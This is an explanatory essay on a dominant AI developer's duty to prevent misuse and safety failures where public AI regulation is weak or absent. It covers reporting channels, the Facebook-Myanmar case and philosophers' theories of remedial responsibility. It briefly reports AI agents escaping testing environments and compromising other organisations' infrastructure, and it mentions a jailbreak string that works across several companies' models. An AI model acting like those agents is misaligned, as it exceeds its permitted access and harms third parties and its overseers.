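# The responsibility of a dominant AI developer for preventing harm where no public authority governs AI

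## What dominance, absence of government and responsibility mean here

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are among them. When someone uses one of their systems to do harm, or a system does harm that nobody asked for, people tend to expect the company to step in, whether or not the law requires it. Whether the company owes them this is a question of both moral philosophy and law. The question is harder to answer if one developer is far ahead of the rest and no public authority governs AI.

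Suppose a bookkeeper at a furniture shop borrows a colleague's laptop and finds a chat window open. Over several days, an AI system has helped the colleague prepare to extort money from a dental clinic, advising him on which employees to write to, how to word the threat and how to move the payment. He has not sent anything yet, and she has to decide whom to tell.

The police can investigate the colleague, since extortion is a crime with or without AI, but they cannot alter the system or easily find out whether other people are asking it for the same thing. The company that runs the system can close the account, look for others like it and change how the model responds. In California, members of the public can also confidentially report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, through a portal linked from Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration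 Center*, but a planned extortion of a dentist almost certainly does not qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) sets out the definition, which requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has already happened.

That leaves her with the police to deal with the man and the company to deal with the AI system. The company is then the addressee, meaning the body that people in fact report to and expect to act. Her case is one of misuse, in which a person uses an AI system harmfully and against the developer's rules. In a safety failure, the system itself does something harmful or unauthorized that no user intended. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents got past internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

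### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the colleague sends the messages and the clinic pays. Asking who is responsible could mean asking whose acts caused the loss. His acts were the main cause, though the system's help also contributed unless he would have managed just as well without it. The question could also be about who is to blame. He acted wrongly, but the developer did so only if it was careless, for instance if it had ignored warnings about exactly this use. Or the question could be about who is legally liable, meaning who has to pay damages or face punishment. Courts decide that by legal rules (for damages, chiefly tort law, the law of civil wrongs) that do not match judgments of blame very closely.

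Finally, one can ask whose job it was to prevent this. The dispute over dominant AI developers is about that task. Cause, blame and liability concern harm already done, while the task of prevention exists before anything has gone wrong and may belong to someone who had no part in creating the danger. A fire brigade, for example, has the task of putting out fires it did not start. If it fails to turn up, it is to blame and perhaps liable. People confuse these meanings partly because having the task often makes a later failure blameworthy.

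A public body assigned the brigade its task, but nobody has assigned an AI company the task of protecting dentists from extortion. The company still has de facto responsibility for such harms if people expect it to act against them and it does. That responsibility rests on habits and expectations, which don't show that the company ought to have the task. People may bring their reports to a developer because it handles them well, or only because they can find no one else.

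### Three degrees of absent government

A governing order for AI would be a public authority that can set rules for AI, enforce them and hear complaints. Some of these parts can be missing while others are in place, so "no government" can describe several conditions. The mildest is *ordinary law only*, where no legislature has made rules for AI but the general law of fraud, computer crime and consumer protection still binds everyone. Under *rules without enforcement*, standards for AI developers exist but nobody can compel a developer to follow them. The most complete absence is *no reach*, where the harm falls outside whatever rules and powers exist because it happens in another country, at a stage of development that the statute leaves out, or through a model that no one controls any longer.

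At the federal level, the United States governs AI developers only through ordinary law, which applies to other companies too. In September 2026 CNA found no federal statute aimed specifically at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a developer for misleading claims about safety, and the Justice Department could argue that a company knowingly or recklessly let its system commit a crime. But a developer that sees something alarming in testing may not have to publish anything if no data has leaked and no investor or consumer has been harmed.

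Six AI companies also signed an accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is a fair example of rules without enforcement, because it is voluntary and a company that misses its deadlines breaks no law. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027.

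Three states have gone further. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both start at the beginning of 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes, so in December 2026 only California's law is binding. California can fine developers, and New York will soon be able to. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as requiring companies to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Just Security's spring 2026 essay *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither the Californian nor the New York law lets a regulator halt a deployment or demand substantive safeguards. The states therefore enforce honest disclosure, but the developer still decides how safe is safe enough and remains mostly responsible for preventing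 harm.

These statutes give less attention to complaints than to rules. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from the public. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's reporting form will have to include the reasons why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is a lot to ask of someone without technical expertise. New York's Act also gives injured people no right to sue under it. Critics of SB 53 told CalMatters (2025) that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and discrimination. Someone with a complaint about either is in much the same position in California as in a state with no AI law.

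The European Union comes closest to having a public authority that governs AI. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. But developers still make many of the judgments themselves. The Just Security essay, written before these powers began, objected that the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks without specifying by how much or how to measure the reduction.

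The other difficulty is the Act's reach, which the summer's break-ins have brought into dispute. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had got out of testing environments and into other organizations' systems. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, because some read it as covering only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official takes a middle position, that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the narrower reading prevails, a European firm attacked by a model under test in California would have no AI regulator to turn to, even though the EU has the strongest AI regulator of the jurisdictions compared here.

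No international body can give a developer a binding order. The table shows where each jurisdiction stood in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Rules made for frontier developers | What an authority can do | Degree of absence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No statute; a voluntary accord | Apply general law | Ordinary law only | CNA |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | Fine up to $1 million per violation | Order for disclosure, none for the level of safety | CNA, The Paypers |
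| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027: similar, with reports within 72 hours | From 2027: fine up to $1 million, then $3 million | As California, once in force | The Paypers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027: similar, plus independent audits | Nothing under this law before 2027 | Ordinary law only until then | The Paypers |
| EU AI Act | Transparency and risk mitigation | Since August 2026: demand information, evaluate models, fine up to 3% of yearly sales | Order for models on the market; reach over testing in dispute | Mondaq, Bloomberg |
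| International | None that bind a developer | Nothing | No reach | |

Developments since October have not yet changed any row of the table. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that one of its two sponsors is now rewriting. The bill would create a power that federal law lacks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The original text would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*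 (2026) reports that stricter state laws would still apply under the outline of November 19.

On November 18, Governor Newsom published recommendations that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but they are still proposals. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit for AI enforcement. In Brussels, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic for December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Government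 is therefore absent to different degrees in different places, and the American rows may look quite different in a year.

### Whether any developer is dominant

A dominant developer is a frontier developer so far ahead in capability, or so widely used, that most harms of a given kind involve its systems. A developer can be dominant for one kind of harm but not another, because one company may have the best overall model, another the most users, and a third the only model with a particular dangerous skill.

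Overall capability is the weakest basis for calling a developer dominant. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, recorded 17 changes of the lead from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. A prevention scheme built around the leading company would have had to move to a new one every couple of months. The count does not show how wide each lead was, but a narrow lead would also weaken the case for dominance, because a criminal turned away by the leader would lose little by going to the runner-up.

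A lead in users is probably steadier than a lead in capability, since most people do not change assistants each time a rival releases a better model. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven on Earth. A company with that many users is likely to see a large share of the attempts at harms that take no special skill, such as the extortion letters. It will miss some, perhaps including the worst, because a careful criminal can pick a system with less supervision.

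Someone who wants to misuse AI can also choose a model without safeguards. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models, so a leading developer's refusals can help prevent harm for some time. Those refusals help much less once an open-weight model can do the same thing, and as the Just Security essay observes, nobody can withdraw weights after their release. No developer is dominant in the sense that matters for preventing harms that open-weight models can already enable, however many users it has.

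So far, a developer has come closest to being the single dominant one in one dangerous skill, attacking a computer network from beginning to end. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this skill on a simulated network called a cyber range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in May. For about a month, Anthropic had the only model known to have this ability, though AISI can report only on the models it has tested. Anthropic alone decided who could use the model, and it gave access to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. A different decision could have led to a great deal of damage within that month.

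Dominance has so far been partial and short-lived, so the case of one developer whose systems are involved in most serious harm is partly hypothetical. The bookkeeper's situation does not depend on that case, because she will write to whichever company runs the system on the laptop, whether it ranks first or fifth. Dominance would change how many such letters one company receives and how much of the harm it could prevent by acting alone.

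## How reports of misuse and failure come to the developer

The bookkeeper will end up writing to the company because the alternatives can't readily help her. She has seen a few screens of text and knows her colleague's name. She needs someone who can work out which system produced the text and which account he used, and then cut him off. The police would have to ask a court to make the company hand over his conversations, which takes time, and they would still depend on the company for the answer. AI regulators keep no copies of anyone's chats.

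If the colleague used the developer's own service, its staff can do all of this in an afternoon, because they have his account details and the logs of what he typed and what the system answered.

Suppose the company does so and writes back to thank her. She tells the story at work, and the next person who finds something similar goes straight to the company. After enough of these cases, the company employs people to read reports, and lawyers start advising their clients to write to the company. The police see few such cases, so they get little practice with them. In this way, a company can become the usual recipient of reports without anyone having decided that it should.

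People may keep sending reports to the company even after it has handled them badly for years, if they have nowhere better to go. The best evidence for this comes from a social network.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook was the dominant platform for online incitement in Myanmar. In mid-2018 about 20 million of the country's 53 million people used it, roughly as many as used the internet at all, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned and paid for. Most mobile phones on sale came with Facebook already installed, yet the company had no office or staff in the country. "Social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media," the chairman of a United Nations inquiry told reporters, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018).

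Much of the incitement was against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom the army attacked and drove out in large numbers in 2017. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar found that the authorities had condoned hate speech and repeated its themes in milder language. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) used posts from 43 Facebook pages to examine the army's own role in spreading hatred. People who filed complaints about abuses often faced intimidation, and the mission concluded that nobody could obtain accountability inside the country, so someone who saw a call to murder on Facebook could hardly expect help from the state. A draft law for an independent telecommunications regulator had come out for consultation in May 2017, but the government never sent it to parliament.

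Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Groups in Myanmar fire back at Zuckerberg* describes two chain letters that spread through Facebook Messenger in September 2017. One warned Buddhists that Muslims would attack on September 11, and the other warned Muslims that Buddhist nationalists would attack the same day. Messenger had no function in Myanmar for reporting a message. Local groups noticed the letters and emailed people they knew at Facebook on September 9, when the letters had already been spreading for three days. The resulting panic led to at least three violent incidents, but nobody died.

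The following spring, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in an interview reported by The Irrawaddy that the company's systems had stopped such a message. Six Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) replied in an open letter, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." They wrote that they had reached Facebook only because they knew senior employees personally and had a confident English speaker among them. Users could not mark a report as urgent, and the groups knew of no Burmese-speaking employee they could contact in an emergency. Seven months after the chain letters, they had still not heard what Facebook had done about the case. The open letter got a faster response than the email had. Zuckerberg wrote back the next day to apologize, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* (2018).

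The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar used Facebook's ordinary reporting channel to report a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" because he had allegedly cooperated with the mission. Commenters demanded his death, and users shared the post more than a thousand times. Facebook responded to four separate reports by saying that the post did not break its rules. The mission then wrote to an official company address and got no answer. Facebook took the post down several weeks later, after a contact inside the company helped, but months afterwards the mission found at least 16 copies still in circulation. In 2015 the company reportedly had fewer than five Burmese-speaking moderators, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018).

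These accounts come from people whom Facebook served badly, so they don't show how it handled the average report. No outsider could find that out, because Facebook could not supply figures for Myanmar alone. But in its product policy statement, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), Facebook accepted BSR's conclusion that it had not been "doing enough" before 2018.

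BSR consulted around 60 people in and around Myanmar, and some of them resented their role. "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us," one said. Civil society groups had been raising concerns since 2012. They did much of the work of a complaints office without access to the company's data, and they continued through years of poor results because only Facebook could remove posts.

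Facebook improved a good deal during 2018. By August it had 60 Myanmar-language reviewers, and it was finding 52 percent of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, up from 13 percent at the end of 2017. In the third quarter it acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar, according to Facebook (2018). In August it also banned 20 people and organizations, including the commander-in-chief of the army. The ban took away one of his main ways of speaking to the public, though no court in Myanmar had power over him.

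BSR welcomed the ban as a bold move but warned that the attention on Facebook might distract people from the government and the army, which had the legal duty to protect human rights. The warning had some merit, but it also suited Facebook, which was paying for the assessment. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticized BSR for avoiding the difficult questions the UN mission had raised about social media and mass atrocities.

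More recent evidence suggests that reporting posts to Facebook still accomplishes little, even though the company has received such reports for years. Human Rights Myanmar, a monitoring group, followed 232 hateful Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026. It chose posts that it judged serious enough for international law to permit or require their restriction. More than half disappeared before the group reported them, although the users who posted them may have deleted some. The group reported the rest and appealed where it could, with few results, and over a third of the 232 were still online after a month. Many rejections arrived at strikingly regular intervals, so the group suspects that some reports timed out without anyone assessing them. The sample is not representative, and the group could not see how Facebook made its decisions.

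The Myanmar case differs from most AI misuse in two ways. In Myanmar the state took part in the harm, whereas an American or a German who discovers an extortion plan can usually call a functioning police force. Local groups could also look for hateful posts because these are often public, but conversations with an AI system are private, and the bookkeeper saw one only because she happened to borrow the laptop it was on. Outsiders will probably report a smaller share of AI misuse, so the developer will have to find more of it itself.

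### Where an AI report goes astray

A developer can close accounts only on its own service. If the colleague had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on the laptop, the company that trained it would have no logs to read and no way to cut off his access. The bookkeeper's letter could at most influence the next version. If the colleague had used the model through a hosting company, that company might have the records, but few people would think of writing to it.

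People outside the developer often can't tell which AI system was involved. The dental clinic would receive a threatening message with no sign of how the sender wrote it. Even the bookkeeper might see only the name of an app built on another company's model. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers say that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Users can reach Anthropic's Claude, for example, through the company's website, an interface for programmers or other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms in the study have a field for the model's name but few fields for the other details.

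A complaint about the developer itself, such as a claim that it concealed an alarming test result, raises a different problem, because the people at the company who receive it have a reason to ignore it. A public office is the natural place to send such a complaint, but California's portal is only for the most serious cases.

Reports, mostly those about flaws, can also go astray because several developers have the same problem. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that makes it possible to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. An incident is an event in which an AI system has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Unlike the bookkeeper, who found misuse by one man, a researcher who discovers how to get around a model's refusals has found a flaw that may affect every user of several companies' models.

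Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI misuse and failures. Four belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest to security bodies, incident databases and similar organizations. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including developers that receive reports and researchers who send them. Some of the researchers tried an early version of a new reporting form on real flaws they had found.

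Only three of the 12 reporting systems let people report anonymously. Nine offered some way to make a report public, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organizations. The number of fields ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on the form used by MITRE, an American research organization. The developers' forms covered only their own AI systems. The table shows seven of the 12 reporting systems, with figures from Longpre and colleagues.

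| Form | Systems covered | What it is for | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content reports | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI reward programme | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
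| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Hazards, vulnerabilities, incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Three of the developers' four forms are for reporting vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and they mainly serve security researchers. Only OpenAI's form for content reports would suit the bookkeeper, but it would not let her stay anonymous, which may matter a great deal to someone informing on a colleague. The developers may well read a message she sends some other way. The study compared forms and published policies, so it cannot show how often or how quickly a company acts on a report.

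### One flaw in five developers' models

Suppose a researcher finds a string of text that makes a model answer questions it should refuse, and the same string works on models from four other companies. Whom should she tell?

She could write to each company separately. The developers' forms in the table have between four and nine required fields, so five similar forms would need 20 to 45 answers, many of them identical. The companies may also differ in which reports they accept. Google, for example, distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts only three in its reward programme. If she gives up after two forms, three companies may never learn of the flaw. Even if she completes all five, the companies will repair it at different speeds, and the first to publish its solution may show attackers what to try on the others.

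Suppose one of the five companies has 80 percent of the users. One advantage of this dominance is that a researcher could protect most of the people at risk by filling in a single form with four to nine required answers, and a busy researcher might reasonably stop there. But attackers can move to the other four companies, whose users are no safer than before. The dominant developer now knows of a weakness in its competitors' products and has to decide whether to tell them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness, and they suspect that commercial rivalry discourages it. The dominant developer also could not make its competitors fix the weakness.

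The researcher could also report the flaw to a neutral coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software companies deal with security flaws. A coordinator contacts the affected companies privately, gives them time to prepare repairs and works out with them when to publish. The researcher fills in one form, with 13 required answers, and does not have to give her name. The developers also risk less by discussing a weakness with CERT/CC than with one another, since it does not compete with them.

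For a shared flaw, reporting to a coordinator such as CERT/CC is clearly the best of the three routes, because all five companies hear about it and nobody has to rely on a competitor's goodwill. However, it takes the researcher more effort than sending a single form to the dominant developer, and she has to know that such coordinators exist. Few of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to knew about them.

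The method also works less well for AI than for ordinary software. A program usually either has a given security flaw or does not, while a model may give a dangerous answer only once in fifty attempts. Developers can change a model behind a website without users noticing, so a coordinator may be unable to reproduce last week's failure. CERT/CC also has no user logs and cannot close accounts, so it could do nothing about the bookkeeper's colleague. A report about that colleague should still go to the developer.

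Longpre and colleagues have built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that would let the researcher write one report and send it to several developers, coordinators and databases. It has six required fields and does not store the report centrally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the consultations, which may help with adoption. So far the team has only early impressions from testers, and no figures on whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. It would save the researcher from retyping her report, but someone would still have to get five companies to agree on a date.

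### Developers' channels as complaint mechanisms

After its experience with Facebook, the UN mission recommended that social media companies in Myanmar take the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as a baseline (the passage is reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*). Under Principle 31, an effective complaint mechanism outside the courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning. A company that runs its own mechanism should also base it on dialogue with the people who are meant to use it. The principle concerns people whom a company's activities have harmed, so it is a demanding standard for a form that mainly collects security bugs, but a fair one when people turn to the company because nobody else can act.

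Developers do badly on access. Many of the researchers in Longpre and colleagues' consultations did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels or could not tell which one applied to their case, and a bookkeeper without their expertise is unlikely to do better. The channels are not very predictable either. Researchers were unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish, and who else would see what they sent. Principle 31 calls for a known procedure with a rough timetable, and for keeping people informed of progress. The Myanmar groups had none of this during the seven months they waited to hear back about the chain letters.

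An equitable process would give the person complaining reasonable access to the information and advice she needs. This is hard when the company has the complete logs and she remembers only a few screens. The company cannot simply show her the logs, because they contain her colleague's private conversations. He has rights too, and he may be innocent, perhaps because he was writing a crime novel. A channel compatible with human rights therefore has to protect the person in the report as well as the person who sends it, especially if the company might give his name to the police. Principle 31 offers little help with this, since it mainly covers disputes between a company and someone it has harmed.

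Developers can contribute most by learning from reports. A single good report can lead to a change in the model that protects every user, which is more than a police investigation of one man would achieve. But other companies learn nothing from a report that the developer keeps to itself, and outsiders cannot judge the result unless the developer discloses how many reports it received and what happened to them.

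Legitimacy is the criterion that a developer cannot meet through its own efforts alone. The official commentary on Principle 31 states that a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide its outcome alone. It recommends seeking agreement through dialogue and, where a ruling is needed, leaving it to an independent third party. A developer could fund such a body or agree to accept its decisions. CERT/CC is independent, but it coordinates repairs and does not rule on complaints. As things stand, if the company closes the bookkeeper's report without acting on it, she can send it again, as the UN mission did with Facebook.

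## Whether the ability to prevent harm creates a duty to prevent it

Since the company can act on the bookkeeper's report, many people would say that it ought to. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A grave harm threatens someone.
2. This developer can prevent it at reasonable cost.
3. Nobody else can prevent it, or nobody else will.
4. Whoever is in that position ought to prevent the harm.
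5. Therefore this developer ought to prevent it.

People usually leave the fourth step unstated because a familiar case makes it seem obvious. A man walking past a pond sees a child drowning. He does wrong if he walks on, even though he did not push her in and in many places no law requires him to help.

In *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, the legal scholar Stepan Wood (2012) sets out the conditions that philosophers usually place on a duty to prevent harm. The threat must be urgent, meaning that it is severe, imminent and to something as important as life or liberty. The rescuer must have both the ability and the opportunity to help, which in the case of a drowning person could mean knowing how to swim and being nearby. Helping must also require little sacrifice. Some philosophers add that the duty applies only if nobody else is better placed to help.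 Wood thinks there are good arguments that companies have this duty too.

A stranger who heard of a plan to extort money from a dental clinic probably would not have the kind of duty that the man at the pond has, because the plan isn't urgent enough. The clinic could lose a good deal of money, but nobody is about to die. If the plan were to set fire to the clinic during opening hours, the stranger would certainly have that duty. Much of what people report to a developer is probably closer to the extortion than to the fire, so a duty limited to rescue would not cover most reports.

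The developer's ability to help is also less clear than the swimmer's, because a developer can often make a harm less likely but can seldom rule it out. Closing the account takes a few minutes, but the colleague can carry on with an open-weight model or write the letters himself.

*The Capacity to Aid* (2019) discusses a further difficulty, raised by the political philosopher David Miller, which is that the word "capacity" mixes how effective someone's help would be with how much it would cost them. A developer might stop more extortion than anyone else by having staff read every conversation, but at enormous expense. A bank might stop somewhat less by holding suspicious payments for a day, which would cost it very little. The developer's greater effectiveness doesn't settle which of them should act.

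### Whether anyone else can act

More than one party can usually prevent a harm. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) borrow a theory from criminology that helps to identify these parties. According to this theory, a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there. A *handler* can restrain the offender, a *guardian* can protect the target and a *place manager* can control the setting. For a teenage shoplifter, these might be his mother, a shop assistant and the owner of the shopping centre.

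Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the theory to 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules without a person directing them, such as the attack on Hugging Face. They assign the duty of prevention to whoever holds each position and separate that duty from blame and legal liability. The developer is the handler of its own agents because it trains and monitors them, so it has the main responsibility for preventing most types of incident. Software registries and hosting sites manage the places that the agents pass through. The AI system has no responsibility for prevention because it controls none of the conditions that produced its behaviour.

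The study leaves out human misuse, so applying its scheme to the extortion plot is an extension. The offender is now a man, and his employer or his wife may have more influence over him than the AI company, which runs the service he uses to plan. The clinic can protect itself to some extent, a bank can stop the payment, and the police can arrest him, but only the developer can close his account or search its logs for similar plans. The argument supports a duty to do those particular things, but not a general duty to keep dentists safe from extortion.

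Having control over something does not prove that a party has a duty to use that control. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat control only as a reason to consider giving the party that duty. They add that a victim who could have blocked an attack with better security did not necessarily have a duty to do so.

Others may also be able to act but fail to. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, asks what fairness requires when some countries ignore a climate agreement. The countries that comply could do exactly their share, do more to make up for the others, or do less because the others are cheating. A developer faces the same choice if the police ignore the bookkeeper. In an emergency, it probably has to do more than its share, because the people in the clinic are in just as much danger when the police fail to act. Outside emergencies, it can fairly complain if a government leaves it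 to do police work year after year.

Dividing the task among many parties is risky because, as Miller observes, if a duty falls on "human beings collectively", each person can pass it to someone else. Wood discusses a case in which the customers in a bar watched a rape and did nothing. He argues that each had a duty to try to get the others to help stop it, even if none of them could have stopped it alone. A developer that cannot stop a type of attack by itself has a similar duty to approach the companies that could help.

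AI experts tend to give developers and governments together the main responsibility for addressing AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025, in which the experts answered anonymously, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own.

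Experts rated different groups' responsibility for AI risks on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 or 5 for most. People who are affected by AI but may not use it received only 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them, along with AI users, the most vulnerable. One participant gave governments "extreme responsibility for managing these problems, even more than private companies".

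The ratings can't show whether ability creates a duty, because each one combined how far an actor ought to take the lead, how capable it was and how much it contributed to the harm. An expert could have scored developers highly for their technical skill alone. The panel was also unrepresentative, since 79 percent came from Europe or North America and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. But the experts clearly did not think capable developers made governments unnecessary.

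### What connects one party to a harm

Even if only the developer can take some useful step, there may be better reasons for it to act than its ability. Miller looks for such reasons in his work on remedial responsibility, the duty to put a bad situation right, which may fall on someone who did not cause it. The philosopher Thom Brooks quotes his starting point, that it is "morally intolerable if (remediable) suffering and deprivation are allowed to continue". Someone must relieve them, so Miller asks what connects particular people or nations to the victims. He is mostly concerned with deprivation that already exists, but his reasons also apply to threatened harm, since preventing an extortion is usually better than compensating for it.

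Miller identifies six ways a party may be connected to a harmful situation. It may have caused the situation, or be morally at fault for it. It may have to answer for the results of its decisions even without being at fault, as when a factory's lawful emissions damage a neighbour's crops. It may have benefited from the situation, belong to the same community as the victims, or be able to help. Miller does not rank these connections, so if they point to different parties, one has to judge how strong each is in the particular case.

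The theory nearly always assigns the duty to somebody, though not always to the party who deserves the burden. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that a state could cause suffering in another state and escape the duty to remedy it. In the extortion case, the colleague is to blame for the harm he causes, but he does not intend to stop, so the duty to prevent it falls to the developer. This seems acceptable as long as the developer's intervention does not reduce what the colleague owes. If the clinic has already paid, he still has to return the money.

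Ability is only one of the connections in Miller's theory, and those who use the theory often combine ability with others. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024), for example, argues that rich people should help because they are able to, the situation is urgent, and they have a special relationship to it.

Robert Goodin comes closer to basing a duty on power over the outcome. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argued that we have a special responsibility to protect people who are vulnerable to our actions and choices, and that this responsibility is stronger the more our choices affect them. Parents have to look after a child because the child depends on them, whether or not they promised to. The clinic is vulnerable to the developer in this sense if closing the account would probably stop the extortion, but hardly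 at all if the colleague would have another model running within ten minutes.

On Goodin's view, a dominant developer owes more than a small one because more people depend on its decisions. But Goodin also objected to arrangements in which people need something that only one party can provide and that party may withhold at will. His theory therefore implies that the developer has a duty to protect people and that everyone has a reason to end their dependence on it.

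Iris Marion Young's social connection model spreads responsibility more widely. Writing about clothes made in sweatshops, Young argued that everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them, without necessarily being to blame. People with more power or privilege may have to do more, but they can fulfil the responsibility only by acting with others. For a dominant AI developer, those others would include competing developers, companies that build apps on AI models and the customers who pay for those apps. Her account is little use to an employee who has to decide this afternoon what to do about the bookkeeper's letter, but it is more useful for explaining why developers should cooperate on a flaw that affects all their models.

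### Whether power gives companies duties

Unlike a passer-by, a company exists to do a particular kind of business, and its power may resemble a government's. The main international standard for what companies owe people is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. John Ruggie, the political scientist who drafted them as the UN's special representative, rejected the idea that companies have to prevent whatever harm they can.

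Earlier UN documents had described a company's responsibilities in terms of its "sphere of influence". Draft norms from 2003 would have given companies, within that sphere, the same general type of duties as states. As Wood recounts, Ruggie objected that "influence" could mean either *impact*, the harm that a company's own activities or relationships cause, or *leverage*, its ability to affect what others do. He based companies' responsibility mainly on impact. Under the Guiding Principles, companies have to respect human rights whether or not the state fulfils its own duties.

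A company's responsibility depends on its part in the harm. If it causes the harm, it has to stop. If it contributes, it has to stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. If it has not contributed, but a business relationship links its products, services or operations directly to the harm, it should use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm. If it lacks enough leverage, it should try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if it can't.

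Ruggie gave several reasons for not going further. Being able to prevent something does not by itself mean that one ought to, and a duty based on leverage alone would hold companies responsible for abuses they had no part in. A rich company in a small, poor country might end up performing public functions without a democratic mandate, and the government would have less reason to learn to perform them itself. Governments and others could also exploit such a rule to manoeuvre companies into doing their work.

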